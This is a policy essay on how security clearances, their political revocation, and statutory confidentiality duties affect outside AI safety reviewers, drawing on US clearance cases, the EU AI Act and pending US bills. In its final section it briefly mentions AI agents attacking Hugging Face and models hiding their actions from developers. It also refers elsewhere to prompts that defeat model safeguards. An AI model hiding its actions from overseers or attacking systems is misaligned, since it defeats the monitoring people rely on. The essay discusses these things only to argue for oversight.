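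The government can punish an author for skipping review even if the book contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book revealed classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the review system after five former officials argued that it gave agencies too much discretion.

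Officials can also use prepublication review to delay an embarrassing book. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, spent months revising his memoir in 2020 until the career official reviewing it was satisfied that it contained nothing classified. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he concluded that it still contained classified information. The government sued, but a judge refused to block publication because copies had already gone out across the country. A delay of months could make an article on a frontier model out of date.

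### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs led CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, during the 2020 election and publicly contradicted Trump's claims that the vote was rigged. Trump fired him that November. On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum revoking Krebs's clearance and ordering a review of his conduct in government. The memorandum also directed agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Trump signed a second memorandum that day imposing the same measures on Miles Taylor, another former official, and naming the University of Pennsylvania as an organisation associated with him.

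SentinelOne said fewer than ten employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the memorandum without involving the company. No court seems to have ruled on the memorandum.

Krebs's case is the closest recent parallel to an AI reviewer's, because he had made a technical judgement about security that the president disliked. The action also affected his colleagues. When Reuters asked 33 large cybersecurity companies and three industry groups about the action against SentinelOne, only one would comment, though dozens of security experts signed an open letter defending Krebs later that month.

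### Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than 20 years. One of his clients was the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In a memorandum of March 22, 2025, Trump told every agency to revoke Zaid's clearance. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists others named in the memorandum, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton.

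Zaid sued in May and won a preliminary injunction on December 23. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali noted that the government admitted having skipped its usual process. No agency had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk, so the judge did not have to second-guess an expert's prediction. He found that Zaid was likely to win on three grounds:

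- The government had retaliated against him for legal work that the First Amendment protects.
- It had damaged his career and reputation without due process.
- It had interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

The government appealed on January 6, 2026. The next day it told the judge that it would obey the injunction for now, but left open the possibility of intelligence agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed the case as ongoing in July.

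The ruling would give an AI reviewer less protection than it gave Zaid. She has no legal clients, so the third ground would not help her. The second ground depended partly on public insults, including an official press release that accused Zaid and others of having "abused public trust for political purposes", so she might not have that claim if the government revoked her clearance quietly. Her remaining ground would be free speech, but the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If she wrote her finding as a government adviser, it would probably have no protection.

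A more careful administration could also avoid Zaid's main argument by following the usual steps first. An official could open an individual assessment, then revoke the reviewer's clearance, citing her relatives abroad. After *Lee*, a court in Washington would probably refuse to consider whether the relatives were the real reason.

### The law firms

In 2025 Trump also signed orders against law firms associated with his political opponents. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of their clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts. According to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*, the orders also directed agencies to end contracts with businesses that used the firms.

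Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in district court. The judges held that the orders were unconstitutional, mainly because they punished the firms for their clients and legal positions. Nine other firms made deals with the White House and promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work.

On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would abandon its appeals, then changed its mind within a day, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reports. The court heard the case on May 14, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* describes the judges pressing the government on the difference between "national security" and the vaguer "national interest".

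Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* quotes a lawyer who saw the clearance provisions as one of the government's best chances of a partial win. One judge, Neomi Rao, asked whether precedent allowed the court to decide that part of the dispute at all. The firms could therefore win on contracts and building access but lose on clearances. According to the article, a ruling was expected within weeks, but none seems to have been reported by early December.

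### How the same power could reach an AI reviewer

Suppose a nonprofit researcher with a Top Secret clearance concludes that the NSA's benchmark badly underrates a model the White House is promoting. An official who wanted to stop her would have several options, some easier than revoking her clearance.

| Action | Effect on the reviewer | How she could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding she has no need to know | Loses access to this model's results | No appeal under the order |
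| Suspending her access | Must stop all classified work at once | No appeal under the order unless the agency moves to revoke |
| Revoking her clearance | Loses access everywhere | Reply and appeal; courts consider only the method |
| Ending her employer's contract | Loses income and perhaps her sponsor | Usually only a claim for money |
| Delaying approval of her article | Can't publish | Complaint to the agency, then a lawsuit |

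Suspension alone could end her review. Zaid lost access to a whistleblower complaint he had helped write, and she could lose access to her own classified notes. His injunction came 276 days after the memorandum, which is longer than the average wait for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance. Even if she won an injunction as quickly, the government's 30 days of access to the model would have ended eight months before it.

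Revoking her clearance could also hurt the nonprofit that employs her. If she is its senior manager, its own clearance depends on hers. Other staff might lose access, as some did at SentinelOne, and a developer with large government contracts might hesitate to hire the nonprofit again.

Colleagues might then become more cautious without being told to. A reviewer could describe a serious flaw as "an area for further work", or choose a less awkward subject. WDBO, a Florida news station, reported that lawyers for the firms made a similar point in court, arguing that lawyers can't represent clients zealously "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals". This damage is hard to measure because a softened report looks the same as one that honestly found only minor problems.

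The best-known precedent is the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. As an outside adviser in 1949, he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in 1953 and voted in June 1954 not to restore it, one day before his consulting contract expired. The charges against him included his advice on the hydrogen bomb, though the commission said it based its decision on his character and associations. The government cancelled the decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been unfair.

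The political pressure on AI testing in 2026, such as the dismissals at CAISI, did not depend on clearances. Reviewers without a clearance can therefore still be pressured, but officials have fewer ways to stop them from publishing.

### The contract clause in NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, which also called for the reserve of outside experts, added a way to put pressure on companies. It directs officials, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies.

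The policies are broad. They call for rapid adoption of AI, require rigorous testing, forbid companies to disable or restrict a system that the military depends on, and bar the national security agencies from developing or using AI to embed "ideological bias". The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or provide for notice or appeal.

The clause seems aimed at developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many observers see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain on September 25. The ruling concerned a developer, but it suggests judges may defer to security arguments about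 contracts too.

An official might still argue that an evaluation company's repeated warnings about a military model were obstructing rapid adoption. That would be a poor reading of the memorandum, which itself demands testing. The greater danger is indirect and arises when the evaluator is a developer's subcontractor. If an agency ends the developer's contract, the evaluator could lose both the work and the need for classified access that justified its clearance. In its 2026 alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements, which would give officials another reason to end a contract.

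Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the permitted reasons. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep an evaluator that the White House disliked, but it would have to tell the White House about the waiver.

### The government's case for quick revocation

The government has good reasons to cut off access quickly. Someone who learns that officials suspect them could copy files the same evening. Jack Teixeira's superiors warned him but left him with access, and he went on leaking. A mistaken suspension is unfair to an honest reviewer, but a spy who keeps access could get people killed.

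Court review also has dangers, because explaining a revocation in court might expose the informant or intercepted message behind it. Judges see one case at a time and don't answer for the damage if they restore access to the wrong person. In its appeal against Zaid's injunction, the Justice Department argued on constitutional grounds that the executive branch decides who has access to secrets and that judges should not second-guess it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026).

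These arguments support fast suspension better than they support final decisions that nobody can review. A reviewer who has lost access can't copy anything while a court considers her case. Judges with access to classified evidence already hear criminal cases and some employment disputes involving secrets. The government's position also goes far beyond protecting informants. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a revocation even if the reason was the person's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026) in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

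### Safeguards

#### Fixed terms

An agency could appoint reviewers for three years and promise to dismiss them only for a stated security or performance reason. This would stop officials from quietly declining to renew a reviewer after an awkward report. But the president could still revoke her clearance, which would prevent her from doing the work, so the agreement should keep paying her until an appeal ends. At the $20,000 annual retainer in the earlier standing-pool example, that would cost at most $60,000 per reviewer over the three-year term.

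#### An independent appeal

The current appeal panel answers to the agency head who may have ordered the revocation. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel is more independent. It hears cases from officials and contractors who have already appealed within their department, but it only advises the department, which makes the final decision.

Congress could go further by letting a cleared judge review whether a revocation was retaliation. The judge would have a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and the reviewer would have no access in the meantime. *Egan* and *Lee* both leave room for such a law, although the government would surely argue that it violates the president's constitutional powers. Existing law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing to Congress or an inspector general, but it relies on reviews inside the government. A reviewer who published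 her finding instead of reporting it through those channels might not be protected.

People may have to sue to enforce even a right to an internal appeal. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July a divided appeals court ordered two agencies to let dismissed intelligence officers appeal. The government asked the full court to reconsider in August, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. The case concerned dismissals rather than clearances.

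#### Several sponsors

A reviewer who has work from both the Energy and Commerce Departments doesn't lose all of it when one of them drops her. This protects her against a hostile agency but not against the president, whose memorandum on Zaid went to every agency. An allied government could offer some protection by clearing its own reviewers, though the United States could still refuse to share its material with them. Assigning each review to several people would also help, because one suspension wouldn't stop the review.

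#### A right to report that access ended

The contract could let a reviewer announce that the government had withdrawn her access, with the date and a list of the unclassified parts she had not finished. She would reveal nothing about the classified evidence or the reason for the decision. Readers could tell a review that was cut short from one that found no problems. The announcement would not prove retaliation, since some withdrawals would be justified. A reviewer suspended over a private matter should be free to say nothing.

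This is the cheapest safeguard and the hardest to oppose on security grounds, because it gives nobody access to a secret. It would work better with public totals of withdrawn clearances, which would show whether withdrawals rose after critical reports. In September 2014 GAO found that the Defense and Homeland Security Departments could count revocations and the reasons for them, but not how many people had received a proposal to revoke their clearance. Revocation counts would leave out anyone who resigned after receiving a proposal, as a reviewer under pressure might well do.

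## Legal confidentiality duties as an alternative to clearances

Most safety evidence is unclassified and belongs to companies, so Congress could protect it with a law that requires reviewers to keep it secret. Reviewers would then not depend on a clearance that could be taken away. Several American laws already protect private companies' sensitive information this way, including the security plans of nuclear power plants. The people who read those plans need some vetting, but not a clearance.

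### What a nondisclosure agreement lacks

Most outside reviews now depend on a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the reviewer promises to keep the developer's information secret. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors will presumably sign NDAs too. Two parties can sign an NDA in a day, whatever the reviewer's nationality, and its terms can be strict. Brundage and colleagues suggest a restrictive NDA for information that auditors can see only on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues would add technical controls borrowed from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of the files a reviewer opens.

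Breaking an NDA is not a crime. Prosecutors can charge someone with stealing a trade secret, but they must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. A reviewer who leaves her notes on a train meets neither condition, and one who posts a safeguard weakness online to impress her friends may not have committed the crime either.

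An NDA also binds only the people who sign it. A court can still order a reviewer to hand over her notes in a lawsuit. If the developer gives a report to a federal agency, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can usually withhold commercial information that the company keeps private, but it may have to defend that decision document by document. Congress can remove that burden by exempting a whole category of records from disclosure.

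The most worrying gap is that a reviewer who finds something dangerous may have to keep quiet or be sued. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but a dangerous model may not violate any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but an outside reviewer is not the developer's employee.

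A good contract could fix this by letting the reviewer warn a named agency. But the developer usually writes the first draft, and a small nonprofit that wants to be invited back would find it hard to insist on adding that term. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

### Secrecy laws that don't require a clearance

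The table compares seven existing arrangements with a Secret clearance. The chemical weapons inspectors work under an international treaty, and the others work under American law.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Vetting | Maximum penalty | What can become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees | None of its own | One year in prison, and dismissal | What another law authorises |
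| Safeguards Information (nuclear sites) | Anyone who receives it | Fingerprints, FBI records, job history, education and references | Two years in prison; 20 if meant to harm the US or help a foreign country | Findings that reveal no security details |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Anyone who receives it | Training; a background check if the government asks | Civil fine | What the government releases |
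| Sensitive Security Information (transport) | Transport companies and others with access | A background check if the government asks | Civil fine | What the government releases |
| Bank examination | Examiners, banks and their advisers | Federal employment checks for government examiners | One year in prison for an examiner who reveals borrowers or their collateral | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or examination reports |
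| Chemical weapons inspectors | Staff of the international inspectorate | Member countries can reject an inspector | Dismissal; possible loss of immunity from prosecution | General information about inspections |
| Census Bureau's outside researchers | Researchers who take an oath | Background check | Five years in prison | Results that identify no person or business |
| Secret clearance | The cleared person | Government investigation, and normally US citizenship | Ten years in prison per count for leaking defence information | Nothing classified without approval |

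#### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, already covers officials who test AI models at the Commerce Department. It also covers outside experts whom an agency appoints as special government employees. It generally does not cover a nonprofit's staff, even when they see the same documents under a contract.

Congress could extend the Trade Secrets Act to outside experts, as it already has to people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the act is a weak deterrent because prosecutors hardly ever use it, and the Supreme Court held in 1979 that a company can't sue under it.

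#### Safeguards Information

The confidentiality law for nuclear sites is the closest match for AI safety evidence. In 1980 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect details of how licensed plants guard their reactors and fuel. The company that runs a plant writes and owns its security plan. The plan is unclassified, but anyone who receives it must keep it secret.

The law also lets the commission withhold information only if it finds that disclosure would significantly increase the chance of theft or sabotage, and it must apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. A similar law for AI could cover unfixed safeguard weaknesses and the prompts that defeat a model's filters. It should not cover board minutes, because releasing them would embarrass a company without helping an attacker.

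The rules for Safeguards Information are much more open to critics than the clearance system is. Even a group that challenges a reactor licence can get access if it needs the information for its case and its representative passes the background check. If officials decide that the representative isn't trustworthy, she can ask an administrative judge to review the decision.

#### Chemical plants and transport

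The laws for chemical plants and transport also protect companies' own security plans from disclosure, but enforce this with fines. The chemical programme lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. A secrecy duty for AI reviewers would need to outlast the programme that created it, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would still be dangerous after the programme ended.

The best-known dispute over reporting danger arose under the transport rules. In July 2003, days after the government warned of possible hijackings, the air marshal Robert MacLean received a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. He complained to his superiors, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It fired him in 2006 for disclosing Sensitive Security Information, although it did not formally label the message that way until later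 that year.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the whistleblower in Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean. Federal whistleblower law doesn't protect public disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that this exception covers bans in statutes but not in agency regulations. If Congress copied the usual confidentiality wording into an AI secrecy law, it could accidentally remove this protection from government testers. Private reviewers never had it. The new law would have to specify whom they can warn, and protect them when they do.

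#### Bank examiners

Banks must let examiners read almost anything they hold. The examiners' ratings are secret, and a bank can't publish its own. This secrecy helps prevent runs on banks with bad ratings, but it also keeps depositors from learning about problems until regulators take formal action. If Congress copied this model for AI, the public might know only that a review had taken place.

An AI law could punish a developer that uses a rival's leaked secrets, which may deter more leaks than threatening a reviewer who has little money. Regulators punished Goldman Sachs in a similar way. Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined Goldman in 2014 and got confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and neither went to prison, but Goldman paid regulators more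 than $86 million.

#### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors of many nationalities into factories, including private ones. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. Countries can reject individual inspectors in advance, so a government that distrusts one person doesn't have to refuse the whole inspection.

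The treaty also has rules on what inspectors can see when one country accuses another of cheating. The inspected country can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick a sample of buildings to enter. It can limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. No country is known to have requested such an inspection, so these rules are untested. An AI developer could similarly let reviewers choose 50 incident logs at random, or answer a narrow question about training data without showing the data.

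#### Sworn researchers at the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau lets academics study its confidential records if it approves their project and they take a lifelong oath of secrecy. Non-citizens can qualify, usually after living in the United States for three of the past five years. The academics work in secure data centres, and staff check before publication that the results don't identify anyone.

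This check is much narrower than a government review of classified writing. It is meant to protect the people and businesses in the records, so an economist can publish a conclusion that the government dislikes. An AI law could similarly limit the check to details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

### Article 78 and the EU's independent experts

The European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty of confidentiality. Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities can request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

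Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets no penalty for an expert who leaks. The consequences depend on the expert's contract, national law and, for officials, EU staff rules, so the same leak could be a crime in one country and a contract dispute in another. The article refers to an exception in EU trade secrets law for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The EU's whistleblower law also covers reports of violations of the Act.

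The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can test a model if a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this testing. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

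The experts must have relevant technical skill, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. They don't need a security clearance unless they handle information classified by the EU or a member country. Some can come from a scientific panel of up to 60 people, whose members must publish a declaration of interests. The independence rule could be harder to meet than any background check is to pass, because many of the best evaluators have contracts with developers.

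There seems to be no public case of the Commission appointing an expert under Article 92. In 2025 the Commission invited bids, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help in assessing risks such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Buying that help gave the AI Office more expertise but didn't test whether an outsider can examine an unwilling company's model and keep the company's secrets.

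### The American bills

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth, but none is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

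The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside reviewer. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. The very largest would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. Both would get unredacted documents and access to staff and systems.

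Neither would need a clearance. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show technical skill, sound methods and independence from the AI industry. The bill requires no criminal record check and sets no citizenship rule, although the Commerce Department could add requirements through regulations.

The developer would decide most of the secrecy terms. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it could make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. For verifiers, the bill allows only reasonable terms that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. To stop a verifier from disclosing a prompt that defeats a biological safeguard, for example, the developer would have to argue that the prompt was confidential business information, even though the real reason for secrecy is that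 a terrorist could use it.

Verifiers could warn the government even if their contracts prohibited it. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The public would get a redacted version of each report with an explanation of what was missing, and the department could check whether the developer had removed too much.

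The protection against leaks is much weaker. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break the verification rules. The bill sets no comparable fine or prison term for a verifier's employee who leaks. The developer could sue for breach of contract, and the department could revoke the verifier's licence if the verifier had failed to meet its obligations. The bill also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If an employee carelessly leaked a safeguard weakness and an attacker used it, the victims probably couldn't sue the verifier.

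The bill exempts verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption doesn't mention state public records laws, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The bill also requires verifiers to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. Every verifier would then hold an archive that hackers might want, and the bill sets no security standard for it beyond what regulations or the developer might impose.

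#### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Beyer as saying that they were still asking experts to comment on the text. The three released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

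*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If these evaluators were federal employees, the Trade Secrets Act would bind them without any new secrecy clause. An agency could also sponsor them for clearances. The public would gain less than from an outside review, because officials would need permission to publish. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

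Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues mention no clearance requirement in either bill, but their article compares the bills' main powers and could easily have left one out.

#### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The article mentions no clearance or background check. Registration alone would identify the evaluators but wouldn't establish whether they should be trusted with a developer's secrets.

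Under Anthropic's deadline, evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the verifier recognises the danger. If a reviewer found such a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, Anthropic's deadline would apparently not start for another seven weeks, unless she finished early.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise part of the draft. A revision should start the time limit when the evaluator finds the danger.

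### Speed, supply and enforcement

A statutory duty would let in many people whom the clearance system excludes. In the earlier illustrative estimate, dropping the citizenship requirement and keeping the other middle values doubles the pool from 135 people to 270. The true increase could be larger, because more academics might accept a promise to protect specific details than a lifelong duty to get classified writing approved.

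Using a legal confidentiality duty instead of a clearance would also be faster. If the biologist in the 30-day example needed only a background check like the one for nuclear sites, and it took two weeks, she would have 16 days left to work. She could also complete the check long before any model appeared, since the ban on building pools of cleared employees applies only to clearances.

A legal confidentiality duty would not give an outside expert access to classified threat data, so she still couldn't judge a model's abilities against those of real attackers. A law protecting company secrets wouldn't change this unless it also changed the rules for classified information.

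A faster check also finds less, especially about someone who grew up abroad. But there is little evidence that full investigations prevent leaks, so a faster check seems reasonable for most documents. It is less suitable for access to model weights, where a developer could also apply to outside experts the stricter checks on foreign contacts that Khawam and Schnabel propose for its own staff.

The main weakness of legal confidentiality duties is enforcement. The Trade Secrets Act is rarely used, which suggests that a new duty might rarely be enforced either. A reviewer who has returned to a country that won't extradite her has even less reason to fear prosecution. Congress could strengthen enforcement by letting the developer sue over leaks, authorizing fines for the reviewer's employer if its security is poor, and requiring the government to publish how many leaks it has investigated. The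 law should punish only people who knowingly disclose protected details. Otherwise, reviewers could face prison for an honest mistake in a footnote, and many would refuse the work.

The law would also do little about a newspaper that received the leak. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia couldn't punish a newspaper for accurately reporting a confidential inquiry into a judge. The ruling left open whether the state could punish participants in the inquiry. A reviewer who agrees to secrecy in return for access is in a similar position to those participants, so Congress can probably bind her much more tightly than it can bind the press.

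A licensing scheme would also give officials some power over reviewers, since they could refuse or revoke a licence. But the *Egan* decision, which keeps courts out of most clearance disputes, would not apply to an ordinary licence for handling company secrets. A reviewer could ask a judge to look at the evidence and decide whether the stated reason for refusing or revoking the licence was genuine, though this might take months.

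### Clearances for the classified part only

A government could combine the two systems in one team. Most members would be lightly vetted and bound by statute to keep information confidential, and a few with clearances would handle only the classified questions.

Suppose eight reviewers assess a model's hacking ability, and only two have clearances. The other six run unclassified tests, study the company's monitoring and write their findings first, so that nothing classified can get into their report. They then give their transcripts to the two cleared reviewers, who use a government network to compare the transcripts with intelligence about real attackers.

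The two cleared reviewers need a way to tell the other six what they concluded. Before the review starts, the agency could approve three answers: that the classified evidence makes the danger look greater, smaller or about the same. The public report would print the answer the reviewers chose next to the unclassified findings. Because officials would already have approved all three, they couldn't block one just because it was awkward. Sometimes even one of these answers would reveal too much about what the government knows, and the agency would have to refuse to approve them before the review began.

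Only two of the eight reviewers would need a clearance, and so a sponsor and an eight-month wait. If either lost it for political reasons, the other six could still publish. However, two people working alone may make a mistake that nobody else can catch, so a second cleared pair could check the most important cases.

Critics could object that the most serious evidence may all end up in the classified part. If so, the six uncleared reviewers would spend their time on paperwork and minor faults. Their public report might look reassuring even if a classified annex described a model that could disable a power grid.

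This objection is largely right for nuclear weapons, since an uncleared reviewer can check little more than whether a filter blocks the questions it is supposed to block. It is also partly right for hacking, because the NSA's threshold is classified.

The case for clearances is less convincing for other dangers, including some of the gravest, such as a company losing control of a model. METR and Redwood Research used unclassified transcripts to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A reviewer doesn't need intelligence reports to discover that a company fails to monitor its training runs, or that a model hides its actions from its developer. Tests of a model's biological capabilities can also draw on published papers.

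The classified share of the tests could still grow. An agency could add a few classified questions to a public test, or pay a developer to repeat an evaluation as classified government work. Officials might have good reasons each time, but after several years the uncleared reviewers could have little left to examine. A law could require the agency to keep an unclassified version of every test where it can, and to publish how many tests it has classified. The public could then see whether the number was growing, but would still depend on Congress or an inspector general to find out whether the reasons were good.
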